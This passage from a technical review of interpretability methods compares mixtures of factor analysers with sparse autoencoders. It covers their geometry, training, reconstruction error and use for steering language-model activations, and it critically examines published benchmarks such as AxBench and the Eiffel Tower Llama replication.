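This formula is easiest to read from right to left. We subtract the centroid, divide each coordinate by its noise variance so that noisy coordinates count for less, and take the dot product with each loading. The inverse at the front corrects for overlap between the loadings and shrinks the estimates somewhat.

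For component 1 in the example, this is (1 + 4)⁻¹ × 2 × 2.5 = 1. The component therefore reconstructs x as (0, 0) + 1 × (2, 0) = (2, 0). The closest point on the line through the loading is (2.5, 0), which has a coordinate of 1.25. The model gives a smaller coordinate because factors near zero are more common, so part of the displacement is probably noise. The model also gives a standard deviation for the estimate, here 0.45. Ghahramani and Hinton point out that PCA has no equivalent measure of uncertainty.

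As with SAEs, the vector for detecting a factor can differ from the vector for steering with it. If a loading is (1, 1, 1) and the noise variances are 0.1, 0.1 and 25, the detecting vector is proportional to (10, 10, 0.04). The third coordinate barely affects detection because it is so noisy. Steering by adding the loading to an activation would change all three coordinates equally.

The full reconstruction combines the components in proportion to their responsibilities:

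x̂ = r₁(x)(μ₁ + W₁ẑ₁) + … + r_K(x)(μ_K + W_K ẑ_K)

Component 2 alone would reconstruct x as (4, 0.8). The weighted average of the two reconstructions is (2.71, 0.28), which is closer to x than either. In a space with thousands of dimensions, one responsibility will usually be close to 1, because small differences in fit add up over many coordinates. Shafran and colleagues accordingly describe an MFA as committing to a single component. The reconstruction is then one centroid plus one local offset, W_k ẑ_k.

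This fits poorly with the idea that an activation is a sum of many independent features. If a text can have or lack each of 20 unrelated concepts, there are about a million combinations, too many for each to have its own region. The MFA would have to treat most of the concepts as variation within regions or as noise. Fel, Kowal and Byun report in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that MFAs recovered known shapes from artificial sums much better when made sparse over groups of directions.

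Shafran and colleagues base the case for MFAs on several earlier studies, which found that activations form clusters with related meanings and vary in only a few directions within each cluster. Activations could have some of this structure and some of the kind that sparse autoencoders assume, so the choice between the two models is partly an empirical question.

### Why single loadings aren't special

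Shafran and colleagues emphasise that the meaningful object in a component is the subspace its loadings span, and not any one loading. The reason is that the density depends on W only through WWᵀ. Let Q be any R × R rotation matrix, so that QQᵀ = I. If we replace W with WQ, we get

(WQ)(WQ)ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ

The covariance is the same, so every activation is as probable as before, and we couldn't determine which version is correct from any amount of data.

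For example, suppose a region has two loadings in a three-dimensional space, (3, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), where the first coordinate represents how formal a text is and the second how positive it is. Rotating W by 45 degrees gives the loadings (2.12, 0.71, 0) and (−2.12, 0.71, 0), each of which mixes formality with positivity. Both pairs span the same plane and give variances of 9 and 1 along the first two coordinates. An MFA could learn either pair, and someone inspecting the second pair one loading at a time might conclude that the region has no clear structure.

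The factor estimates rotate too, from ẑ to Qᵀẑ. The local offset stays the same, because WQQᵀẑ = Wẑ. So a trained MFA determines which region an activation belongs to, the region's subspace, and where the activation lies in that subspace, but the choice of axes is arbitrary. With a single loading, as in the earlier example, only its sign is arbitrary.

In factor analysis, the factors have a normal distribution that is the same in every direction, so rotating the axes makes no difference. SAEs don't have this freedom, because the sparsity penalty favours some axes over others.

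We can still choose axes by convention, such as pointing the first loading in the direction where the region varies most, the second in the direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Gepperth's training method produced loadings roughly in this order. The convention makes loadings easier to reproduce, but it doesn't guarantee that each one matches a concept. If formality and positivity varied equally, any two perpendicular axes in the plane would satisfy the convention. If they were correlated, the direction with the most variation would mix them.

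Shafran and colleagues didn't impose such a convention, and they warn that a single loading may not line up with the main direction of variation in its region. They show several loadings with recognisable effects, but if a loading has no recognisable effect, we can infer little from that about its subspace.

### Training

The traditional way to train an MFA is expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between two steps. The first uses the current components to compute each data point's responsibilities and expected factors. The second holds these fixed and solves a set of linear equations for new centroids, loadings, noise variances and weights. EM has no learning rate to tune, and no round of the two steps makes the data less probable under the model.

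Each round of EM has to go through the entire dataset, and 100 million activations from Llama-3.1-8B take up about 800 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Gradient descent can work on small batches instead. *Automatic Differentiation in Mixture Models* (2018) describes a gradient-based method for fitting MFAs, and Gepperth trained them in batches of 100 images.

Shafran and colleagues also used gradient descent. For a batch of B activations, they minimised

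L = −(1/B) (log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(x_B))

The training loss is the average negative log-likelihood, which is low when the mixture assigns high density to where activations occur. Training adjusts the centroids, loadings, noise variances and weights together, so the regions and their directions can adapt to each other. Like the standard SAE loss, this loss does not use the language model's output.

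Shafran and colleagues trained 12 MFAs, three sizes at each of two layers in two models. They used layers 6 and 18 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 8 and 22 of Llama-3.1-8B, which they describe as roughly a third and two thirds of the way through each model. The activations came from The Pile, a large public collection of text. Each component had one centroid and ten loadings, so the largest MFAs, with about 32,000 components, contain about 352,000 vectors.

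### Where the centroids start

The centroids' starting positions matter a good deal. Each activation x shifts the centroid μ_k in proportion to r_k(x)C_k⁻¹(x − μ_k). If a component's responsibility r_k(x) is close to zero for every activation, its centroid barely moves, and the component may never become useful.

Gepperth found that the centroids have to settle before the loadings do, or training can get stuck in a poor solution. To avoid this, training updated only the centroids for 15 passes through the data, then everything together for 50.

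Shafran and colleagues instead found starting positions with K-means, a clustering method that assigns each activation to the nearest centroid, moves each centroid to the average of its activations, and repeats. Running K-means on the whole dataset would have been slow, so they used a random sample of 4 million activations. All components started with equal weights, random loadings and an identity matrix for Ψ.

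They compared this with two options that take less computation. One started the centroids at randomly chosen activations, and the other at random points unrelated to the data. They counted the training steps until the log-likelihood stopped changing by more than 0.001, and measured the distances between the final centroids.

| Starting centroids | Steps | Mean distance between centroids (± standard deviation) |
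|---|---|---|
| Random activations | 26,136 | 143.8 ± 106.2 |
| K-means | 28,008 | 108.3 ± 65.4 |
| Random points | 38,880 | 71.9 ± 10.3 |

Starting from random points was the slowest and left the centroids roughly equally far apart, which Shafran and colleagues consider a poor solution. Starting from random activations took about 7% fewer steps than starting from K-means, and the step count excludes the time K-means itself takes. They preferred K-means because it covered the data more evenly and, they say, reached a better likelihood.

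They don't report the likelihoods, so it is hard to judge how large the advantage was. The distances are also inconclusive, since widely scattered centroids could reflect real variety or just a few components stuck in odd places. For a much larger dataset, random activations might well be good enough. None of these measures shows which option gives better candidates for steering.

Comparing the MFA with K-means also shows how much the loadings contribute. Shafran and colleagues measured how well each method reconstructed 10 million activations from Wikipedia, where K-means replaced each activation with its nearest centroid. With the same number of regions, K-means had 1.3 to 1.5 times the error of the MFA. This comparison isn't quite fair, because the MFA has eleven vectors per region and K-means has one. But the smallest MFAs, with around 11,000 vectors in total, did at least as well as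 K-means with 32,000 centroids at all four layers, to the precision reported. So the local directions capture something that extra regions would not easily replace.

### How many regions, and how many directions?

Researchers have to choose K and R before training. Ghahramani and Hinton suggest trying several values of each and keeping the combination that gives held-out data the highest likelihood. This takes a lot of compute for large models. It also favors values that describe the activations well, which may not be the values we want for steering.

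Giving every component ten loadings is a simplification. A region that contains a single word in similar contexts may need only three or four directions, and the other loadings would fit noise. A broad region may need thirty, and the MFA would treat the variation that ten loadings can't capture as noise. Ghahramani and Beal's *Variational Inference for Bayesian Mixtures of Factor Analysers* describes a method that infers both the number of components and the number of factors in each.

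### Steering towards a centroid

Because a centroid is a location rather than a direction, Shafran and colleagues steer by moving the activation part of the way there:

x′ = (1 − α)x + αμ

The strength α is between 0 and 1. At 0 nothing changes, and at 1 the activation becomes the centroid. Rearranging the formula gives

x′ = x + α(μ − x)

This has the same form as ordinary steering, except that the vector μ − x depends on the activation. In the example, moving (2.5, 0.5) towards the second centroid with α = 0.4 gives

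(2.5, 0.5) + 0.4 × (1.5, 1.5) = (3.1, 1.1)

The activation moves up and to the right. If it had started at (6, 2), the same centroid and α would have moved it straight left to (5.2, 2). A centroid therefore gives a different steering vector for every token, so it is only loosely a "steerable direction".

Interpolation always shrinks the distance to the centroid by the fraction α. In the example, the distance falls from 2.12 to 1.27, and the second component's responsibility rises from 0.35 to 0.75. Activations already close to the centroid hardly move, and none can overshoot it. Clamping an SAE feature is similar in that the size of the change depends on how far the feature's value is from its target. But clamping changes the activation along only one direction, whereas interpolation moves it towards the centroid in every direction.

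This has a cost, which is easier to see in the first version of the formula. The term (1 − α)x scales down everything in the original activation. If x is a sum of features, α = 0.4 removes 40% of every one of them, including those that represent the topic and grammar of the sentence so far. The centroid puts back only what is typical of its region. We should therefore expect large values of α to make the text lose track of its context. Shafran and colleagues used values from 0.15 to 0.80. (They say they tried 15 values, but their appendix lists 14.)

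Another option is to add αμ without scaling down x. But a centroid contains what all activations have in common as well as what is distinctive about its region, so adding it gives the activation more of the common part, which it already has. Interpolation avoids this because the common part cancels in μ − x. When Shafran and colleagues tried both methods with 100 components at layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, adding centroids got an average steering score of 0.12, compared with 0.24 for interpolation. The scores varied a lot between components, but the difference is in the direction we would expect.

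### Steering with a local offset

The loadings are directions, so here Shafran and colleagues do use addition:

x′ = x + Wv

The vector v has one entry per loading and sets how far to move along each. With the first component's loading, v = 1 moves (2.5, 0.5) to (4.5, 0.5), and v = −1 moves it to (0.5, 0.5). The offset starts from the activation's current position, so it doesn't bring the activation into the region the loadings came from.

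Loadings have a natural scale, unlike SAE decoder vectors of length 1. Each factor has a variance of 1 in the model, so an entry of 1 in v is an ordinary amount of variation within the region, and an entry of 5 would be extreme. This gives an experimenter a sensible range to start with.

The simplest choice is to make one entry of v nonzero and leave the others at zero, which steers along a single loading. The result then depends on the arbitrary rotation of the axes. One way to avoid this dependence is to take two groups of passages from the same region, average the factor estimates in each group, and use the difference between the averages as v. The offset Wv is then the same under any rotation, but someone has to choose the groups, so the method is no longer entirely unsupervised.

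One can also combine the two kinds of steering, using a centroid to select a broad topic and an offset to select something more specific within it. It is better to add the offset after interpolating, because interpolation scales down anything already in the activation. With α = 0.4, an offset added beforehand would lose 40% of its length. Shafran and colleagues scored only centroids in their steering benchmark. For local offsets, they give examples of the tokens that individual loadings make more likely, which is much weaker evidence.

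## How do the two decompositions differ on the same activations?

SAEs and MFAs are both latent-variable models, which means they explain an activation by hidden quantities that we can only infer. They can also be written in the same form. Shafran and colleagues put all the centroids and loadings of an MFA side by side as the columns of one matrix, then rebuild an activation by multiplying this matrix by a list of coefficients, as in an SAE's decoder. The two models differ in which coefficients can be nonzero together. In an SAE, any small set of features can be active, whereas in an MFA with ten loadings per region, nearly all the weight usually falls on the centroid and ten loadings of a single region.

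For a French text about baseball, an SAE might use one feature for baseball and one for French, and use the same French feature for a French recipe. An MFA might have a region for baseball in which one direction runs from English to French. It would then have to learn the difference between English and French again in the region for recipes. This is wasteful if the difference is the same everywhere. If the difference varies with the topic, the MFA can represent it more accurately, because each region has its own directions.

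| | SAE | MFA |
|---|---|---|
| An activation is | a sum of a few dictionary vectors | a centroid plus a local offset |
| A direction applies | everywhere | within one region |
| Number of terms | often dozens | usually two |
| Basic unit | a single feature | a centroid or a whole local subspace |

### Why a sparse code can single out axes

The axes within an MFA's region are arbitrary and an SAE's are not, because the two methods assume different distributions for the hidden quantities.

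Suppose two independent features each have the value 1 on 10% of tokens and 0 on the rest, and their vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Then 81% of activations are at (0, 0), 9% at (1, 0), 9% at (0, 1) and 1% at (1, 1). With the true vectors, the average L1 norm of the feature values is 0.18 × 1 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.20. If both vectors are rotated by 45 degrees, they can still reconstruct every activation as long as feature values can be negative. But the feature values for every activation away from the origin then have an L1 norm of 1.41, which raises the average to 0.19 × 1.41 = 0.27, so the sparsity penalty is lower for the true vectors.

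A single Gaussian depends only on the mean and covariance of the activations. In this example, each coordinate has a variance of 0.09 and the covariance between them is zero. Rotation changes neither value, so the Gaussian fits equally well whichever axes we choose. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) note in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that we can rotate any multidimensional Gaussian so that its coordinates are independent. In factor analysis, *every* set of perpendicular axes gives independent factors, so requiring independence doesn't narrow the choice.

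Sparsity only helps an SAE choose axes if the activations are sparse along some of them. For a round Gaussian cloud, the average L1 norm is the same for every pair of perpendicular axes, so an SAE's choice between them would be arbitrary too. This may be one reason some SAE features change with the random seed.

A mixture of Gaussians could also find the structure in the example by putting a centroid at each of the four points, which would recover the two features as a set of locations. This works for two features, but the number of locations doubles with each feature we add.

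### Circles and curves

Some concepts are awkward for an SAE because no single direction can represent them. Engels and colleagues call a feature with several dimensions *irreducible* if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are independent of each other or that never occur together. For example, latitude and longitude would be two separate features if they were independent, and dog breeds would be separate features if they never occurred together. A feature whose values lie on a circle is irreducible, because knowing one coordinate narrows the other to at most two values.

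The sparsity penalty pushes an SAE to learn many vectors for a circle, each covering a small part, because with only a few vectors most points would need two active features. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped decoder vectors with similar directions and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, they found the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a circle. In Mistral 7B, they found circles for days and months. The three GPT-2 circles were exceptions among 1,000 groups, and the researchers say it is unclear why they didn't find more interpretable examples.

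Researchers tested whether models use the circles by giving the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They moved the activation at "Monday" to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions correctly, so finding a circle in a model's activations isn't enough to show that the model can calculate with it.

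An MFA with seven evenly spaced regions, each with one loading along the circle, can approximate every point on a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin to within 0.10. An SAE with one active feature per point would need 32 vectors to match that accuracy. With two active features per point, it could reconstruct the circle exactly from three vectors. So an SAE can represent a circle compactly, but the pressure for sparsity discourages the second active feature this requires.

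Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined what happens in practice. A *manifold* here is a curved shape with few dimensions, such as a circle or a bent sheet. They distinguish three outcomes:

- **Capture**: a small, fixed group of features represents the whole shape.
- **Shattering**: each feature covers its own piece of the shape.
- **Dilution**: many overlapping features are active at once, and no small group accounts for the shape.

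Five types of SAE trained on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B were tested with prompts that varied one concept at a time, such as temperature, colour or year. They mostly showed dilution, with each concept spread across many features. Adding more features kept improving the reconstruction well beyond the number of dimensions the concept's shape occupied. When the concept was the year, some features were active for one final digit, and so recurred every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. In a separate test with 48 artificial shapes, SAEs captured the shapes best with about four active features per activation and did worse with either more or fewer. An SAE's sparsity setting can therefore determine whether it captures a curved concept as a whole.

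The difference matters for steering because a single feature may point to only one part of a curve. Suppose we want to move from (1, 0) to (0, 1) on the circle of radius 1. Adding the vector (0, 1) takes us to (1, 1), which is outside the circle and only halfway to the target angle. Interpolating at full strength towards a centroid at (0, 1) would end at the right point, although the path cuts across the inside of the circle.

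### Are the days of the week one circle or seven regions?

Drawing a circle through seven points doesn't show that the model uses the space between them. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in three models in *Spokes, not a Ring*, with their main results from Llama-3.1-8B. They averaged the activations for each day of the week, fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages, and moved activations around it in equal steps. At layer 2, the model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days.

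Engels and colleagues found that phrases like "very early on Monday" shift the activation slightly towards Sunday, which suggests that positions between days could represent the time of day. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, compared with at least 44 degrees between neighbouring days, and phrases about the weather caused shifts of a similar size. They then tested whether the shift affected the hour the model predicted after prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by about a minute at most. Moving it the same distance in a direction off the circle, which they took from the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

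Prompts that expressed uncertainty about the day, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", didn't produce activations in the gaps between days either. The activation moved inwards from one of the two days instead of around towards the other.

These results suit an MFA, which could give each day its own region, but Gupta and colleagues also reported a result that suits an SAE. In nearly 33,000 web page excerpts, activations for the same day were widely scattered, with a typical distance from their average of 0.65 times the circle's radius. The researchers then swapped each of the seven days into every excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven versions from each, which reduced the typical distance to 0.23 times the radius. Most of the scatter had therefore come from the context, which shifted all seven days in roughly the same way.

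An SAE can represent a shared shift with features that work for every day, whereas an MFA with seven regions would have to learn the shift separately in each one. So even for this one concept, the day looks like a choice between regions and the context like a shift added to it.

The weekday results may not generalise far. Weekdays have only seven values, so we might expect them to form clusters. Bhalla and colleagues moved activations between colours and between temperatures, also in Llama-3.1-8B, and the output changed smoothly. Gupta and colleagues warn that smooth changes can result from intervening close to the output, but they didn't test colours or temperatures. They also say that low sensitivity to small changes, which they use to identify natural activations, may not always be reliable.

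### Where each assumption fails

The additive assumption behind SAEs works badly when a concept's values form a shape that one direction can't represent. Shafran and colleagues cite further evidence of complicated geometry, including Gurnee and colleagues' (2026) study of a counting task, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. But a concept can also need many SAE features for other reasons. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Most features were sensitive to only one of these concepts, but predicting a concept as well as possible generally took about ten features. Voice and tense had only two values each, so a circle can't explain why they needed many features.

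Different types of SAE also make different assumptions about shape. Mueller and colleagues, drawing on work by Hindupur and others, say that ReLU SAEs assume concepts are linearly separable, while TopK SAEs assume they differ in angle from the origin. Bhalla and colleagues saw both patterns when they mapped which features were strongest around the weekday circle. Suppose the activations for "cold", "mild" and "hot" lie in that order on a straight line, so that "mild" isn't linearly separable from the other two. A ReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can't be active on "mild" and inactive on both others. An MFA could put a region around "mild".

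The regional assumption fails when many unrelated concepts occur together, since they can't all define the region. It also works badly when the same change occurs in many regions, as with the context around weekdays.

PCA, another unsupervised method, finds one set of perpendicular directions for all activations, at most 4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. Bhalla and colleagues could describe each of their curves with a few principal components, but they had selected prompts in which little else varied. In ordinary text, directions with high variance can mix several concepts. Huang and Hahn's *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) instead divides the space into several subspaces, so a concept can have more than one dimension. However, the same division applies to every activation, whereas an MFA has local regions. The subspaces' dimensions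 also can't add up to more than the space has, while an SAE can have more features than the space has dimensions.

Engels and colleagues hypothesize that an activation is a sum of many possible low-dimensional features, only a few of which are active. SAEs also represent an activation as a sum, but they break each such feature into single vectors. MFAs keep the low-dimensional subspaces, though they normally use only one at a time.

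### Broad and narrow regions

Shafran and colleagues found two kinds of region in their MFAs. A *narrow* region contains a particular token or a fixed pattern of words, such as the word "in" in various contexts. A *broad* region covers a theme, such as emotions.

To count broad and narrow regions, the researchers used GPT-5-mini to classify the pattern in 25 passages with high likelihood under each region. For each loading, the model also labelled the 12 passages with the highest coordinates and the 12 with the lowest, marking each group as semantic (about meaning) or syntactic (about form, such as capital letters or punctuation). The researchers report sampling 250 regions from every MFA, 600 in total, but 250 from each of 12 MFAs would be 3,000, so the sample size is unclear.

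The share of narrow regions grew with the size of the MFA in both Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, but most of Llama's regions were still broad with 32,000 components. The researchers suggest that Gemma's activations cluster mainly by token and Llama's mainly by meaning, perhaps because of differences in normalisation and attention, but they didn't test this explanation. Clusters reflect the largest differences between activations, which may not be the ones that most affect the model's later layers.

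Broad regions tended to have semantic loadings, while narrow regions had more syntactic ones. Semantic loadings also became more common as the number of regions grew. This makes sense if the activations in a single-word region differ mainly in the word's context.

We can trust the labels for regions more than those for loadings. On 29 regions, three people and GPT-5-mini agreed perfectly. On 58 loadings, the average agreement between people was only 0.29 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. GPT-5-mini agreed with the people somewhat more than they agreed with each other, at 0.44. People evidently found it hard to decide whether a loading was about meaning or form, which makes sense because a single loading can mix several patterns.

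A broad region for film genres in Llama-3.1-8B shows what centroids and loadings can look like. Steering towards its centroid makes tokens such as "thriller", "horror", "sitcom" and "romance" more likely. One of the region's loadings promotes "fantasy", "tale" and "RPG", another "sitcom", "television" and "series", and a third "detective", "espionage" and "spy".

The second is a narrow region for the token "National". Its centroid promotes "Association", "Institute" and "Museum", and its loadings separate different ways of continuing the phrase:

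- "Register" and "Historic"
- "League", "Football" and "Hockey"
- "Commission", "Committee" and "Congress"

Almost all of these words could follow "National" in a name. A description based only on the token where the activation occurs would miss them. An SAE with a large enough dictionary might have separate features for "National" in the names of sports leagues and government bodies (feature splitting). The MFA keeps these uses together in one region, which would help someone browsing the results see that they are related.

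### A concept can cover several regions

Concepts can also split across an MFA's regions. Shafran and colleagues describe a neighbourhood of emotions in which separate regions cover narrower topics such as happiness and surprise. To check how common this is, they took 670 components from the MFAs with about 8,000 regions and found the three centroids nearest to each. They then used GPT-5-mini to judge how many of the three shared the component's main theme.

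For 61% of components, at least one of the three neighbours shared a theme with the component. At least two did for 36%, and all three did for 20%. This averages to 1.17 neighbours per component, so about 39% of neighbouring pairs shared a theme. Randomly chosen pairs would probably share one far less often, since the regions cover so many different subjects, but Shafran and colleagues don't report that comparison. Someone looking for all the regions for a concept can start with the nearest centroids, but will have to check each of them.

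Shafran and colleagues criticise SAEs for spreading concepts over directions that have no built-in relation to one another. MFAs group each region's loadings by construction, which reduces this problem within regions but not between them.

Related features in an SAE may be easier to group than related regions in an MFA, because several SAE features can be active on the same token. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to group SAE features for colours, days and temperatures, the similarity of the decoder vectors didn't reveal the right groups, but statistics on which features were active together worked much better. They tested only three features for each concept, however, and Engels and colleagues had some success with decoder similarity. In an MFA, one region usually has nearly all the responsibility for an activation, so there is less information about which regions are active together.

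### Are 96% of an MFA's terms interpretable?

Shafran and colleagues also compared how easily people can understand each method's description of a single activation. They took 50 activations from The Pile for each method and divided each reconstruction into its terms: one for each active feature of an SAE, and two for an MFA (the centroid and the local offset). They then calculated the *interpretability fraction*:

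IF = total length of the interpretable terms / total length of all terms

If a centroid has length 60, its offset has length 20, and only the centroid is interpretable, the interpretable fraction of their combined length is 60/80 = 0.75. This fraction averaged 0.96 for MFAs and 0.29 for SAEs, each with a reported spread of 0.2.

The gap is large, but the two methods were tested differently. For an MFA's local offset, graduate students compared an activation with the ten activations with the closest coordinates in the same region and the ten with the most distant coordinates. They counted the offset as interpretable if the activation shared a concept with its neighbours that was absent or much weaker in the distant group. This tests whether nearby points resemble each other, without requiring anyone to predict anything from a description written beforehand.

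For each SAE feature, a language model checked whether an existing description from Neuronpedia fitted the token and its context, and the feature counted as uninterpretable if it didn't. But a coherent feature can have a poor description. Templeton and colleagues' descriptions fitted less well at lower activation values, and many of the features active on an ordinary token presumably have fairly low values. The language model's judgements agreed reasonably well with people's (kappa 0.61), so the main problem is probably the descriptions rather than the judgements.

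The formula also favours a method with a few long terms. A centroid is probably long because it includes whatever all activations have in common. An SAE can put this common part into the constant b_dec, which the formula leaves out. If centroids are much longer than offsets, an MFA will score well whenever its centroid has a clear theme, regardless of the offset. Shafran and colleagues don't report the lengths, or separate scores for centroids and offsets.

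The fraction also ignores the part of the activation that the reconstruction misses. K-means, for example, would score 1 whenever an activation's centroid had a clear theme, even though it leaves out all the variation within the cluster. A method can therefore get a high fraction by explaining only the easy part of an activation.

A fairer comparison would give both methods both tests. Researchers could check whether an activation's nearest neighbours by SAE feature values share a concept. They could also describe positions in an MFA's local subspace and test those descriptions on new passages. Until someone does this, the result mainly supports the more modest claim that an MFA gives a person two things to understand about an activation, both of which usually make sense, while an SAE gives a long list of descriptions, many of which don't seem relevant.

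### Which method rebuilds activations better?

The Wikipedia test in which MFAs beat K-means also included public SAEs, with about 65,000 features for Gemma and 131,000 for Llama. The table gives the mean squared errors.

| Layer | SAE | MFA, 1,000 regions | MFA, 8,000 regions | MFA, 32,000 regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 0.592 | 1.098 | 0.896 | 0.800 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 4.595 | 5.430 | 4.678 | 4.477 |
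| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.051 | 0.045 |

(We can compare errors within a row but not between rows, because activations vary by different amounts at each layer.)

In Shafran and colleagues' results, the largest MFA had lower error than the SAE at two of the four layers, which contradicts their statement that SAEs had the lower error in every setting. The largest MFA had about 3% less error at layer 18 of Gemma, and all three MFAs had less than a quarter of the SAE's error at layer 8 of Llama. The SAEs had lower error at the other two layers, where the largest MFA had 35% more error in Gemma and 18% more in Llama.

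The result for layer 8 of Llama is suspicious. Even K-means had an error of only 0.005 to 0.007 there, compared with 0.023 for the SAE. A working SAE with 131,000 features should do better than replacing each activation with one of 1,000 centroids. The activations may have been on the wrong scale for the SAE. Or a few extremely long activations, such as those from the first token of a text, may account for most of the error. A clustering method can give these their own centroid, while an SAE might reconstruct them badly. Shafran and colleagues don't discuss the anomaly, so this row is not good evidence that MFAs are better.

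Layer 18 of Gemma is therefore the only convincing case where an MFA had the lower error, and that MFA was much larger than the SAE. It has about 352,000 vectors, while the Gemma SAE has about 65,000 decoder vectors, or 131,000 including the encoder. The Llama SAE has 131,000 decoder vectors, or 262,000 in total. An MFA doesn't need separate encoder vectors because it calculates responsibilities and coordinates from its existing parameters.

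The MFAs with 8,000 regions have about 88,000 vectors, which makes them closer in size to the SAEs. Leaving aside layer 8 of Llama, their error was higher than the SAE's at every layer, by 2% at layer 18 of Gemma, 34% at layer 22 of Llama and 51% at layer 6 of Gemma. SAEs therefore seem to rebuild activations better for a similar number of vectors.

An MFA needs a large dictionary but describes each activation with only a choice of region and ten coordinates, while an SAE may use dozens of feature values. The number of vectors alone therefore doesn't settle which method is more efficient. The MFA's reconstruction might improve with more loadings per region, since Shafran and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the limit of ten.

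More training data might also help. The 100 million training activations average only about 3,000 per region in the largest MFA, and rare regions would have had far fewer for learning their ten directions.

An MFA also offers fewer candidates for steering than its number of vectors suggests. The largest MFA has 32,000 centroids, about half the number of features in the Gemma SAE and a quarter of the number in the Llama SAE. Its other 320,000 vectors are loadings, which describe only 32,000 local subspaces.

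## How well do sparse autoencoder features steer?

For 24 hours in May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with one SAE feature turned up. The model's replies began to focus on the Golden Gate Bridge (Anthropic, *Golden Gate Claude*). When Willison (2024, *Golden Gate Claude*) asked for names for a pet pelican, the first suggestion was "Golden Gate", partly because of the bird's orange colour. The demonstration made SAE steering widely known, but it involved only one feature and no scores. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes the company's early steering experiments as qualitative.

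### Five hundred concepts

Wu and colleagues built AxBench to compare steering methods on the same concepts. They used 500 concepts and two layers from each of two Gemma 2 chat models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The concepts were automatically generated descriptions of SAE features, so each one already had a corresponding feature.

This made the SAE's score depend on whether the description matched the feature's effect on the output. Prompting, difference in means and ReFT-r1 don't have this problem because they start from the description and never use the feature. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that description quality could affect their SAE results.

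For each concept, the model answered ten instructions from AlpacaEval, a public set of general requests, at each of the 14 strengths. Wu and colleagues chose the strength with the best overall score on five of the instructions and reported the score on the other five. The results for the 9-billion-parameter model were:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
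| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | 0.191 | 0.140 |

LoRA scored about 0.6 at both layers.

Each text's score is the harmonic mean of three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, so it can only be 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. An average of 0.191 therefore means that at most 19% of the texts scored above zero. In the rest, the concept was missing, the model ignored the instruction, or the text was unreadable. For prompting, at least 54% of the texts scored above zero.

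Difference in means used 144 labelled examples per concept, but at layer 31 it scored barely higher than the SAE. ReFT-r1, which also steers by adding a single vector, scored more than twice as high as either. So adding one vector can work much better than it did with SAE features, at least for these concepts.

Five responses are a small sample for choosing a strength. A strength that works 20% of the time will fail on all five responses about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33), and the experimenter may well pass over it. This affects every method that needs a strength, but it probably matters most where successes are rare.

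### The Eiffel Tower

*The Eiffel Tower Llama* (Louapre, 2025) tried to reproduce the Golden Gate demonstration with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Eiffel Tower, to find out why AxBench's results looked so different. The SAE for layer 15, in the middle of the model, had one clear Eiffel Tower feature. The passages that activated it most all mentioned the tower, and its highest recorded activation was 4.77.

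Louapre first added the feature's decoder vector at a range of strengths, using 50 instructions. Below a strength of 5, almost nothing changed. Between 5 and 10, the model began to mention the tower, but its fluency and instruction-following fell abruptly. At higher strengths, it produced strings such as "E E E E E". The best strength was 8.5, roughly half the typical length of an activation at that layer and less than twice the feature's highest value. Anthropic had set its bridge feature to ten times its highest value, and Louapre could not explain why Claude's text stayed coherent at that strength.

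The right strength also depended on the instruction. At a strength of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" by describing itself as a large metal structure, but its answer to a request for business ideas showed no obvious effect. At 11, the business ideas clearly mentioned the tower, but the answer to "Who are you?" was repetitive gibberish. Using one strength for each feature, as most experimenters do, is therefore a compromise between instructions.

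Steering at 8.5 scored 0.44 on 400 further instructions. A system prompt (an instruction given before the conversation) that required every response to mention the tower scored 1.67. The steered texts averaged 1.03 for concept and 1.35 for instruction-following, but only 0.78 for fluency, largely because the model repeated itself.

Some adjustments helped, but all of these versions still scored below the system prompt. Clamping the feature gave better concept ratings than adding its vector, without lowering the other two ratings, although Wu and colleagues had found clamping less effective on Gemma. Penalising repeated tokens and making the sampling less random improved fluency. Wu and colleagues had decided against a repetition penalty because using one often doesn't resemble normal use of a model. Steering with eight Eiffel Tower features at four layers was only marginally better than using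 one, which suggests that the features were mostly redundant.

This result is for one concept, with a different model and judge from AxBench, so we can't compare 0.44 with 0.191. But the feature's description was accurate, at least about what activates it, so a wrong description is unlikely to explain the poor result. Louapre also tuned the steering strength with some care.

### Naming features with Stack Exchange tags

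Jørgensen and Hansen argue that AxBench underestimated how well SAEs steer. They used existing SAEs from Gemma Scope but chose and named the features differently. For names, they used the tags from 11 Stack Exchange forums, including cooking, law and sports.

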